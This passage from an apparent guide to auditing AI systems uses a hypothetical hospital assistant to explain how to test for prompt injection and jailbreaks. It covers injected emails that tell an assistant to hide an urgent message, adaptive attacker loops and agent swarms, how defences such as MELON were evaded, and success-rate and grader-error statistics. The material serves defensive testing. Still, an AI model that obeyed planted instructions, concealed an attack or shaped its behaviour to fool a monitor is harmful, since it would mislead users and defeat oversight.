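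To build such a test, the auditor specifies a legitimate task, where the hostile text will go, the action it should trigger, and the rule for success. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public contest with 41 such scenarios. In one that closely resembles the hospital's case, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a fake marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline.

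Most scenarios therefore had two graders. A program checked whether the model had taken the harmful action, and an AI model scored the final reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it concealed the attack. Auditors should record concealment separately, because a nurse may catch a disclosure that the assistant mentions in its reply but is unlikely to catch one that appears only in the tool logs.

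The contest's threat model favored attackers, who controlled only part of one source but saw the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound on the models' vulnerability within a single turn. That seems right as far as the attackers' knowledge goes, but a more skilled or persistent attacker with the same knowledge could still succeed more often.

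Auditors can test for prompt injection with harmless actions as well as harmful ones. For *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind study, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) built 100 scenarios in which the attacker wants an action that is unrelated to the user's task and usually harmless. In one, hidden text has to make an assistant log a set of vital signs while it books a tutoring session. Such tests are useful because a model may refuse a harmful action when it recognises the harm, yet still follow an attacker's harmless instructions. Actions that are harmless on their own can also add up to an attack, as when a program lists files, encrypts them and deletes the originals. The hospital's auditor could first test whether hidden text can make the assistant look up a clinic's opening hours. If it can, the assistant's refusal to open another patient's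 record depends on the model recognising the harm, or on some other control.

An injection test covers only the places where the auditor inserts the text. Besides the message itself, the assistant may read attachments, earlier messages and notes copied from another hospital, so the auditor should start by listing every source that an outsider can write to.

### Lists of known attacks, combined by program

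The easiest way to produce hostile text is to reuse attacks on language models, which researchers have published in large collections. A program can combine parts of these attacks. For example, 12 pretexts (such as a claim to speak for the IT department), 8 ways of disguising the wording (such as another language or an encoding) and 5 places in a message to hide the result give 480 test messages for each target record. The program can send these overnight. The auditor needs only query access and can repeat the same test after every update.

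AgentDojo, a popular benchmark of simulated assistants with tools, has 97 tasks and 629 security cases, but a single benchmark may be too narrow. *PIArena* (2026), a platform that combines several benchmarks with different attacks and defences, reports that defences that work on one often fail on others.

A list of attacks can't include unpublished ones, and developers can train their models on those that are published. Nasr and colleagues found that one fixed attack, AgentDojo's standard template, still worked in 30% of scenarios on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro without any added defence, although it failed in all of them on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. Kurakin and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the change when they write that fixed attacks no longer succeeded on the leading models by mid-2025.

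### Attacks that a second model writes and revises

A language model can also write the attacks and learn from their failures. Nasr and colleagues describe a loop of four steps:

1. Propose: the attacking model writes several candidate texts.
2. Score: the auditor's program sends each one to the target and rates how close it came to the goal.
3. Select: the program keeps the most promising candidates.
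4. Update: the attacking model sees these candidates, their scores and the target's responses, and writes new ones.

If the score records only success or failure, early attempts all look alike and the search is little better than guessing. In Nasr and colleagues' version, a separate model therefore rated each attempt from 1 to 10, and the attacking model could read what the target had done. They allowed up to 800 queries per scenario, but the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. In another version, reinforcement learning also adjusts the attacking model's weights after each round, so that the attacker gets better at beating one particular defence. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) tests its defence with attackers trained this way, one for each target.

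Kurakin and colleagues replaced the single attacking model with a group. Eight teams of two AI agents searched in parallel, posted notes on a shared board and consulted a ranking of the best attempts so far. Each agent could test 20 candidates, for a total of 320. Google's Gemini 4 Argon withstood weaker Gemini models with 150 queries in all or nearly all of the 100 scenarios. A group of Argon agents succeeded against it in 13 scenarios within 150 queries and in 34 with the full budget. An auditor who used last year's model as the attacker would have found Argon almost invulnerable, so the version of the attacking model belongs in the report along with the number of attempts.

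This method needs no access to the target beyond queries, but it does need an attacking model that will write attacks and a grader that the attacker can't fool. In one of Nasr and colleagues' tests, the goal was to make the target print a certain phrase. The attacker learned to repeat a string many times, because models tend to repeat text from their input. This raised the score but showed nothing about the defence. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand. Attackers trained by reinforcement learning also tend to produce similar attacks, according to Kurakin and colleagues, so the search can stop finding new ones.

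### Human testers

People still find attacks that programs miss. Nasr and colleagues held a contest with more than 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges, and participants beat all of them. On the 29 scenarios that both groups attempted, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people attempted a scenario independently, while the search had one run. The best participant who tried all 29 also did better than the search, with 75%, but two others who tried them all did worse than the search.

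The main weakness of human testing is that results vary with the testers. Dziemian and colleagues' contest drew 464 people, who made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, and a small number of skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results. Successes grew roughly in step with attempts until the contest closed, so the participants were not running out of attacks. An audit with two testers and one week may miss a great deal, and another two testers would probably find different things.

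Kurakin and colleagues suggest that human red-teaming may be reaching its limit, because fewer than 1% of the attacks from that arena succeed against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. But this figure comes from replaying attacks that people had written against other models. Replayed attacks are a fixed list, so a low success rate doesn't show what the same people could do if they had a week to attack the new model directly.

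At the hospital, the auditor might pair a security specialist with a nurse who handles patient messages. The nurse knows what a referral letter looks like and which requests the assistant treats as routine. The nurse can also suggest pretexts an outsider would not think of. Both should log every attempt, including those that fail.

### Why a fixed list overstates security

The evidence against relying on fixed lists comes mainly from Nasr and colleagues, researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions. They tested 12 published defences, most of which had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The defences included adding instructions to the model's prompt, retraining the model on examples of attacks, filtering its inputs or outputs, and planting a secret that an attack would disturb. The team followed the original papers' tests where possible, chose the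 attack most likely to beat each defence, and adapted it to that defence. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

The table gives the share of scenarios in which a fixed attack and an adaptive search each succeeded against several defences. Both used the same benchmark, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
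| None | | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% |
| Model Armor | Google's commercial filter | 28% | 90% |
| PIGuard | A small model trained to detect injections | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the actions | 0% | 89% |

An auditor who ran only the fixed attack would have concluded that PIGuard and MELON stop prompt injection completely. PIGuard helped, but an attacker still got through in most scenarios. When the search succeeded, it typically needed 14 to 46 queries against these defences, far fewer than the 300 in the hospital's threat model.

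Tests of MELON show how attacks can adapt to a defence. MELON runs the model a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless one to summarise the material. If the model takes the same actions as before, they must have come from the material, and MELON raises an alarm. The search succeeded in 76% of scenarios on one open model when the attacking model had no information about this design. When it was given a description of how MELON works, it soon found text that makes the target model behave differently when asked for a summary, and the success rate rose to 95%. A list of attacks written before MELON existed would have included such text only by luck.

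The same reasoning applies to any defence. Its developers know the published attacks and adjust the defence until those attacks fail, so testing it against a list of them measures how well the developers made those adjustments. A later attacker can study the defence and look for what the developers missed. Nasr and colleagues conclude that testers can at most show that they tried hard to break the defence and failed.

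Their results have limits. They gave the attacker large amounts of computing power. When testing filters, they also showed it the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which the hospital's attacker would not see. They used simulated tasks and warn against comparing the defences with one another. They also left out systems that plan all their actions before reading any untrusted text, because the attack was bound to fail against them in most of the chosen scenarios. So the study provides strong evidence against defences in which a model has to recognise an attack, but much less evidence about those that limit what a deceived model can do.

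### Replies and defences in 2026

In later tests, adaptive attacks also succeeded more often than fixed ones, though the gap varied. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the strongest fixed attack with the strongest adaptive attack on each of several defences. On one small open model, the average success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones, and on another the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Both gaps are much smaller than those in the table above. Models, attackers and budgets all differed, so an auditor can't correct a fixed-list result by adding a standard margin.

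Several groups now look for protection outside the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 attacks on nine arrangements of defences meant to stop secrets from leaking. A model wrote the attacks and revised them over hundreds of rounds. Every arrangement that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held used ordinary program code to check each reply before the user received it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This is encouraging for claim (b), but a program can recognise an exact secret, such as a password or a patient number, more easily than a diagnosis, which can be worded in many ways.

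Other defences use fixed rules to decide which actions a system may take, regardless of the model's output. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends testing them with an attacker who knows the rules, tries to fake the labels that mark where data came from, and tries to persuade the people who approve unusual actions. The tester should also count how often the system requests approval, since staff who get too many requests may stop reading them. The paper treats as an open question whether such rules withstand a strong adaptive attack, and warns that without such tests the field may repeat its earlier mistake of trusting numbers that don't measure security.

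Kurakin and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *The Attacker Moves Second*, conclude that developers should combine several layers of defence rather than rely only on training the model. An auditor then has to find out what each layer contributes.

### Testing with protective filters off and on

An attack that fails with the filters on may have failed because the filters caught it or because the model ignored it. Switching the filters off shows how the model responds on its own. This is worth doing early in an audit, when the auditor wants to know how much the product depends on its filters. If the model obeys hidden text most of the time, a filter failure or a new feature that bypasses the filters would leave the records exposed. Switching the filters off also helps when they block nearly everything, because the auditor would otherwise spend the whole budget without learning anything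 about the model. The hospital should allow this only on a separate copy of the assistant that holds invented records.

Tests run without a product's filters can't settle a claim about the product. Kurakin and colleagues ran their main experiments on Gemini models with the outer defences disabled, and their strongest attackers broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 99 of 100 scenarios. In a smaller experiment with the defences on, the model was broken in 6 of 80 scenarios. The difference can't be attributed to the filters alone, because the smaller experiment also used a weaker attacker, different scenarios and only 25 queries for each. To measure what a filter adds, an auditor has to keep everything else the same.

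Suppose that, with the filter off, the hospital's auditor finds messages that make the model request another patient's record in 12 of the 20 target cases. The auditor resends those 12 messages with the filter on, and it blocks them all. This is weak evidence that the filter works, because the search that produced the messages never had to get past it. The auditor then runs a new search against the full product, with the same budget, and in 3 of the 20 cases finds a message that passes the filter and still makes the model request another patient's record. Claim (b) is false only if the lookup tool returns those records.

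The full product also needs testing because filters can interfere with ordinary use. With PIGuard added, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without it. At the hospital, a patient might write, "Please ignore my last message, the pain is much worse now." A filter that looks for attempts to override earlier instructions could stop this urgent message from reaching a nurse. The auditor should therefore rerun the test of claim (a) with the filter set exactly as it was for claim (b).

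## Measuring resistance to attack

An auditor who refutes the hospital's claim (b) still has to tell the hospital how easily an attacker could get a record and whether a later fix makes that harder. Auditors usually measure both with an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal under a stated threat model and grading rule.

### What the rate counts

The same test can produce very different rates. Suppose the hospital's auditor sends 300 messages for each of 20 invented patients, or 6,000 in all. Twelve replies disclose information, all of it about the same three patients. The auditor could report that 0.2% of attempts succeeded, or that the attack exposed information about 15% of the patients. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that published rates are usually of the second kind, counting the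 goals an attacker reached, often after many attempts at each. Many papers don't explain how the successes were counted.

The choice of attacks affects the measured rate just as much. If the auditor adds 6,000 crude messages that never work, the success rate per attempt falls from 0.2% to 0.1%, although the assistant is no safer. The grading rule can also change the result, since 12 successes might become 40 if merely confirming that someone is a patient counts as disclosure. A reader can therefore learn almost nothing about the assistant from the rate alone.

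### Success within several attempts

Let $p$ be the chance that one attempt succeeds, so that it fails with chance $1-p$. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the others, all $k$ of them fail with chance $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

Suppose each message has a 2% chance of extracting a given patient's record. After 35 independent attempts, the attacker is more likely than not to have it. After 100, the chance is about 87%, and after the 300 in the hospital's threat model it is 99.8%. To keep an attacker with 300 attempts below a 5% chance of success, the hospital would need to reduce the chance per message to about 1 in 5,800.

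Attempts in real tests are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test of an Anthropic model from late 2025. Strong prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with 10 and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the 4.7% rate would have risen to 38% with 10 attempts and 99% with 100.

One likely reason for the gap is that some targets are much easier than others. Suppose an attack on the hospital has a 4% chance of success per message against 10 of the records and no chance against the other 10. The average is still 2%, but 100 attempts per record will reach nearly all of the first 10 and none of the rest, so the attacker gets about 49% of the records instead of 87%. Whenever the chance varies between targets, using the average in the formula overestimates the attacker's success.

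Chouldechova and colleagues observed the same effect when they sent 100 harmful requests to two older Llama models and sampled 49 replies to each. They repeated this at different settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. About 20% of single replies succeeded, except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with temperature. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from almost zero to slightly above zero, and over 49 tries a small chance can become a probable success.

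Attempts can also be near-copies of each other. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes two automated attack tools that produced 7,132 and 4,282 working injections against one small model. Researchers then retrained the model on each collection and attacked it again. The model trained on the larger collection was hijacked on up to 19 of 40 tasks chosen because they were easy to attack, compared with 11 for the other. The researchers attributed this partly to the tools reusing a few tricks in new words. One tool had met its own requirement for variety by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. If the hospital's auditor sends 1,000 rewordings of one trick and all of them fail, the auditor has closer to one piece of evidence than 1,000.

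If an attacker learns from each failure, later attempts are more likely to succeed than the first, and the formula gives too low a figure. The auditor should therefore run the full number of attempts in the threat model and count the records reached, rather than calculate the result from the success rate of single attempts.

### How grader error distorts low rates

Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the grader catches, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly flags as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the reported rate will on average be

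$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

Suppose the true rate is 1%, and the grader catches 90% of successes and mistakes 3% of failures for successes. The reported rate is then 0.9% + 2.97%, or about 3.9%. The hospital's 6,000 attempts would include 60 real disclosures. The grader would catch 54 of them and add about 178 false ones, so more than three-quarters of the reported successes would be mistakes. If the true rate were 50%, the same grader would report 46.5%, a much smaller relative error.

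Repeated attempts make false flags more damaging. If the auditor counts a record as disclosed whenever the grader flags any of the 300 replies about it, a grader that wrongly flags 3% of replies will make nearly every record look disclosed, even if the assistant never revealed anything.

An auditor who knows both error rates can solve the equation for $\alpha$, but when $\alpha$ is low, a small mistake in those error rates can change the answer a lot. If the grader wrongly flags 2% of failed attacks rather than 3%, a reported success rate of 3.9% corresponds to a true rate of about 2.1%, not 1%. It is safer for people to read all of the roughly 232 flagged replies. They would still miss the six disclosures that the grader overlooked, so they should also read a random sample of the unflagged replies.

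### Cost to break

Auditors can also express resistance as the estimated effort an attacker would need to succeed, measured in attempts or hours. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the average number needed is $1/p$, or 50 when $p$ is 2%. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies gives about five hours to break the safeguards against biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Over six months, the time needed for some models rose from 10 minutes to seven hours. Testers still broke every system eventually, so the success rate alone would not have shown this improvement.

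In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, estimate the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak. This kind of jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a whole field, such as chemistry. Their imagined attacker has a long list of candidate jailbreaks and tries each on eight requests. If at least half succeed, the attacker tests that candidate on about 100 requests, and stops once a candidate proves reliable. To estimate the cost, the researchers multiply the price of an attempt, the average number of attempts per candidate, the number of candidates tried before one passes, and a correction for near-duplicates.

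Suppose, for example, that an attempt costs 2 cents and one candidate in 10 passes the first test. The attacker makes 8 attempts with every candidate and another 95 with those that pass, an average of 17.5 attempts, or 35 cents, per candidate. If one candidate in 200 passes both tests, finding it costs about $70. The correction applies when the successful candidates share most of their techniques, because a single weakness is harder to find than any one of many. A correction factor of 2 would raise the estimate to $140.

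A dollar figure of this kind covers only the fees for using the model, not the skill needed to build the list or the risk that the provider closes the account. It would mean little for the hospital, because patients can send messages for free. The number of attempts or the hours of skilled work would be more useful.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

In July 2026, Timm and colleagues applied their method to leading models from four companies. They collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources. These included an invented persona, a text encoding, and a fictional manual with a gap for the model to fill. A program combined the techniques at random into 1,000 jailbreaks, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500. The team tried all 1,500 on each model in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They tested each jailbreak on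 small samples first, and used the full set of 72 requests per domain only for those that did well. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to succeed on at least three-quarters of the requests in one domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random | Among 500 expert-guided | Cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
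| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists |

The table gives two kinds of cost. For Grok and Gemini, the cost is total spending divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. For the other two models, where the search found none, Timm and colleagues calculated a statistical lower bound with their formula. FAR.AI's claim of a more than hundredfold gap therefore compares an average with a lower bound. When applied to the weaker models, the formula gives a median estimate across the five domains of $164 for Grok and $393 for Gemini. With these estimates, the gap is still at least 86-fold for Grok and 36-fold for Gemini.

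These figures also depend on the attacker's method. If the attacker skips the cheap first test, Gemini's median rises from $393 to $3,300. Timm and colleagues found the same ranking of models under every setting they tried, so the ranking is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

The results also differ by domain. The random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models, and the expert found none for Grok 4.5 either. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), therefore overstates when it says that $58 was enough for an attack on Grok that worked in every domain.

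The post calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health", because a model that passes has resisted only 1,500 of more than 100 million possible combinations, while one that fails can be broken with simple, mostly public techniques. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, because searching separately against each model would have cost too much. As the previous section showed, these attacks beat most defences. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that a different universal jailbreak did get GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

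Grader error is another reason to treat the counts as minimums. A human check of 600 replies found that the automated grader had wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. If it missed that share everywhere, a jailbreak that truly worked on 95% of requests would score about 73%, below the three-quarters threshold. The check included 100 replies each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but none was a real success, so the grader's miss rate on models from the two companies that did best is unknown. Grader error probably doesn't explain a gap of hundreds to zero, but it makes the zeros less certain.

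The counts may exaggerate the danger because the grader checked whether replies were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct.

### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems and sells protection for them, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. This public website shows results on 17 benchmarks. For prompt injection, it reports the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks compromises the model. That chance ranges from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a report by TechCrunch. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, generally did worse than closed ones. iAfrica quotes Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter as saying that organisations hosting such a model themselves need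 to know what protection it has by default. This would apply to the hospital if it ran an open-weight model on its own machines.

People who repeat these figures can easily leave out that they cover 15 attempts. Fakti.bg, a Bulgarian news site, listed 2.3% and 94.3% as attack success rates without giving the number of attempts. If the attempts were independent, a 94.3% success rate within 15 attempts would correspond to about 17% for a single attempt. Nemotron's rate in Gray Swan's public contest of November 2026 was 11.4%, but that rate is per attempt and comes from human red-teamers, so it doesn't contradict its earlier figure.

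Gray Swan (2026) said at the launch that it pays for its public evaluations itself, keeps full editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. It also does private evaluations for AI developers, and developed 12 of the 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it rates. According to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also co-wrote Dziemian and colleagues' report on the company's earlier injection contest.

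Gray Swan has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the companies it ranks, and it sells a filter that becomes more attractive when models look vulnerable. None of this shows that the results are biased, and Nvidia's model came last on prompt injection despite the partnership. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether the attacks suit some models more than others.

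### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparisons of attack success rates often don't support the conclusions people draw from them. For a comparison to be valid, they say, the quantities behind the two rates must be comparable in principle, and each test must measure its quantity accurately. Comparing a new drug's two-year survival rate with an old drug's three-year rate would fail the first condition.

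AI researchers have compared jailbreak methods that were given different numbers of tries. In one of Chouldechova and colleagues' examples, a paper reported a success rate of 89% for its own jailbreak method and 31% for an established one. But the new method had 392 replies to choose from for each request, and the old one had a single reply. With 392 tries, a 1% chance of success per reply becomes a 98% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 requests without a jailbreak to an older Llama model, 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier study, which used a different grader, had reported success rates of 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on that model and less than 60% for most of the others.

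Many of those 160 requests weren't harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the 10 requests about political activities. A model that answers the other nine gets a worse score without being less safe.

Using the same grader for both systems doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. In another of their examples, two systems have the same true success rate of 50%, and the grader is right 80% of the time on each. But the grader makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, so the reported rates average 46% and 60%.

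Even the ranking of models by resistance can depend on the type of attack. Cisco, a network equipment company, tested 15 models with single prompts and with conversations in which the attacker keeps trying. SC World's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that single prompts succeeded 64.9% of the time against Amazon's Nova Micro and 34.1% against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. In conversations, attacks succeeded 30.9% of the time against Nova Micro and 88.3% against Grok. Switching on Grok's reasoning mode cut its conversation rate to 43.5%, so a comparison also has to state the models' settings.

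The figures that developers publish about their own models are especially hard to compare. VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported injection results for Claude Opus 4.8 on tests that included Gray Swan's, while OpenAI used an internal evaluation for GPT-5.5. Results for a single model can also differ widely between tests. Gemini 4 Argon did well on Gray Swan's tracker, at 2.3%, but the group of attacking agents described in the previous section broke it in about a third of their scenarios. The agents had far more attempts and could adapt them, and the model's outer defences were off.

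FAR.AI's comparison is less open to these objections because it used the same jailbreaks, requests and grader for every model. In the first round, two of the models ran below their highest available reasoning level. Neither broke, although Timm and colleagues expect a lower reasoning level to make a model easier to break.

Using identical attacks is not always enough to compare two assistants fairly. Messages developed against the hospital's present assistant are not adapted to a possible replacement, so the auditor should run a new search against each assistant, with the same 20 invented patients, the same 300 attempts per record and the same rule for disclosure. Both assistants should have the filters and tools that patients would encounter, and people should check the grader's decisions separately for each. Even in this fair comparison, if the search reaches three records through the present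 assistant and one through the replacement, the difference could be due to chance.

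## Testing on data that differs from the training data

The hospital's assistant can fail without an attacker if the messages it receives change. To test for this, an auditor has to work out what kind of change to expect, because different changes call different claims into question.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

Let $X$ be a message and $Y$ its right answer, urgent or routine. The distribution of cases is the product of two factors:

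$$P(X, Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X).$$

$P(X)$ describes which messages arrive and how often. $P(Y \mid X)$ is the chance that a message with given content is urgent or routine. Changes in how common urgent messages are are easier to describe with the reverse factorization, $P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y)$, where $P(Y)$ gives the shares of urgent and routine messages and $P(X \mid Y)$ describes the content of messages in each class.

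| What changes | Usual name | What stays the same | Hypothetical hospital example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs, $P(X)$ | Covariate shift | $P(Y \mid X)$ | A new clinic joins, and many of its patients write in a second language |
| The class frequencies, $P(Y)$ | Label shift | $P(X \mid Y)$ | The hospital opens an emergency phone line, so fewer messages are urgent, but those that are read as before |
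| The relation between input and answer, $P(Y \mid X)$ | Concept shift | Often $P(X)$ | After a drug warning, doctors treat dizziness in patients on that drug as urgent |

A change in the mix of messages can raise the miss rate even if the assistant treats each message as before. Suppose it misses 4.5% of urgent messages from fluent writers and 9% from people writing in a second language. If the second group sends 5% of the urgent messages, the overall rate is 4.7%, within the limit in claim (a). If the new clinic raises that share to 40%, the rate becomes 6.3% and the claim is false.

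If only the class frequencies change, the miss rate stays the same, but the share of flags that are false alarms changes. Suppose the assistant catches 95% of urgent messages and wrongly flags 10% of routine ones. When 100 of every 1,000 messages are urgent, it flags 185, of which 95 (51%) are urgent. If the phone line reduces the urgent messages to 40 in 1,000, it flags 134, of which only 38 (28%) are urgent. Claim (a) still holds, but nurses who see mostly false alarms may start to ignore the flags.

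When the correct answer for an input changes, its old label is wrong. An alarm that monitors only incoming messages can't detect this, and neither can a test that reuses last year's labels. Someone has to relabel messages under the current rules.

Real data shifts usually combine several kinds of change. Hospitals differ in their patients, the tests they order and how staff write notes, and a model can learn these local habits along with the signs of illness. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift*, trained models on records from three hospital systems and tested them on a fourth. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the condition above a random patient who doesn't (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). A standard model's AUROC fell from 0.865 to 0.819 at the new hospital system. Zhang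 and Li describe their data only briefly, so the size of the drop is just an illustration.

### Choosing which changes to test

The auditor can start with the hospital's own records, which can reveal past changes that staff have forgotten. The change log may show that a new message form went live in March, or that a clinic joined in June, and incident reports may show what went wrong afterwards. The auditor can also list ways that cases already vary, such as site, phone app or website, season, and time of day. Nurses and doctors can add changes that aren't in the records because they haven't happened yet, such as a new vaccine that will prompt unfamiliar questions.

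No audit can test every change on such a list. The auditor could rank the changes by how likely each is and how many urgent messages it could affect, then decide which ones to test before seeing any results. Otherwise the hospital could leave out the clinic where the assistant did badly. For a change with no data, the auditor can estimate a worst case from existing data, as the next section explains.

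### Subgroups, shifted datasets and matched pairs

D'Amour and colleagues use three types of stress test, and each needs different data. To test by subgroup, the auditor picks a feature, such as the patient's language, and calculates the miss rate for each value. This requires only the existing test set, provided it includes the feature for every case. This test can reveal a failure that doesn't show in the average, like the 40% miss rate in the report's first example.

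Results from small groups can mislead, though. If a group has 50 urgent messages in the test set and a true miss rate of 8%, which is within the 10% limit, its measured rate will still exceed 10% about one time in five by chance. With eight such groups, the chance that at least one appears to fail is about 85%. D'Amour and colleagues checked for this kind of noise when they compared skin-disease models across skin types. They shuffled the skin-type labels at random among the images and measured how much the models' results varied. The real variation was larger than shuffling usually produced for one skin type, with 798 images, but not for another, with 437. A subgroup test also can't cover a clinic that contributed no data or a feature nobody recorded.

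To build a shifted dataset, the auditor collects cases from a different source, such as the new clinic, or transforms existing ones. New cases need fresh labels, which are often the main expense. Testing on this dataset gives a failure rate for the change as a whole but doesn't identify the cause, because the clinic's patients may differ in age, language and illness all at once. Labeling standards can differ too. If the clinic's nurses call more messages urgent than the hospital's nurses do, the assistant will seem to miss more urgent messages at the clinic. The same people should therefore label a sample from both places.

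In a matched-pair test, the auditor changes one thing about a message, such as its spelling, and compares the outputs for the two versions. If the right answer should stay the same, nobody has to label the message, because any difference between the outputs is a fault. Suppose the auditor adds typing errors to 200 messages that the assistant sorted as urgent, and the assistant then sorts 30 of them as routine. The typing errors caused those 30 changes, which neither of the other tests could have shown.

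In a matched pair, the edit can change more than the auditor intended, as when a translation turns "crushing pain" into "strong pain". The 15% in the example doesn't measure how often the assistant would fail in use, because the auditor chose how many typing errors to add. An assistant that sorts everything as routine would pass every test that expects matching answers, so the auditor should include pairs whose answers ought to differ, such as "the pain has gone" and "the pain has got worse".

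### Identically trained models that fail differently

In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues also explained why identically trained models can behave so differently on new data. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models with similar held-out scores. Developers can't use these scores to tell the models apart, so which one they get depends on chance.

The paper illustrates the idea with a simple model of an epidemic. The model has two unknowns, the rate $\beta$ at which an infected person infects others and the average number of days $D$ a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow at a daily rate of about $\beta - 1/D$, so the early data determine only this difference. For example, $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ and $\beta = 0.7$ with $D = 2$ both give a rate of 0.2 and fit the early data equally well.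 But in the first case about 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second about 5%.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines chance elements of training such as the starting weights. On ordinary test images, their average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 percentage points. If the scores followed a normal curve, the best and worst of 50 copies would differ by about 11 percentage points on the pixelated images. Scores on ordinary images did not reliably indicate which copies would do better on the pixelated ones.

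D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing with medical images. They trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, again varying only the random starting point, this time for the final stage of training. They then tested the models on photographs from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. The models' scores varied more on these photographs than on the standard test set, and the smaller sample doesn't fully explain the difference. Two of the models gave similarly reliable risk estimates on the four familiar cameras, but their reliability clearly differed on the new one.

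Language models of the time had the same problem. When 100 versions of the model BERT rated how similar pairs of sentences were, all of them agreed closely with human ratings (correlations of 0.87 to 0.90). The researchers then had each version compare sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with the same sentence about a man or a woman. The association between professions and gender correlated with US employment statistics at 0.7 in some versions, but only 0.3 in others.

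Each retrained version therefore needs its own stress test. Even if the developer retrains the hospital assistant's model on the same data with the same settings, and the held-out score doesn't change, the new version may fail at a clinic where the old one did well. An auditor who can have the model retrained several times can also investigate the cause of a failure. If every copy fails at the clinic to the same degree, the training data probably contribute to the failure, as the surgical ink in the skin-lesion images did. If only some copies fail, the developer can choose a better one. Retraining today's largest language models dozens of times is impractical, so auditors will usually have to test the one version that the hospital uses.

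### Do synthetic corruptions predict natural shifts?

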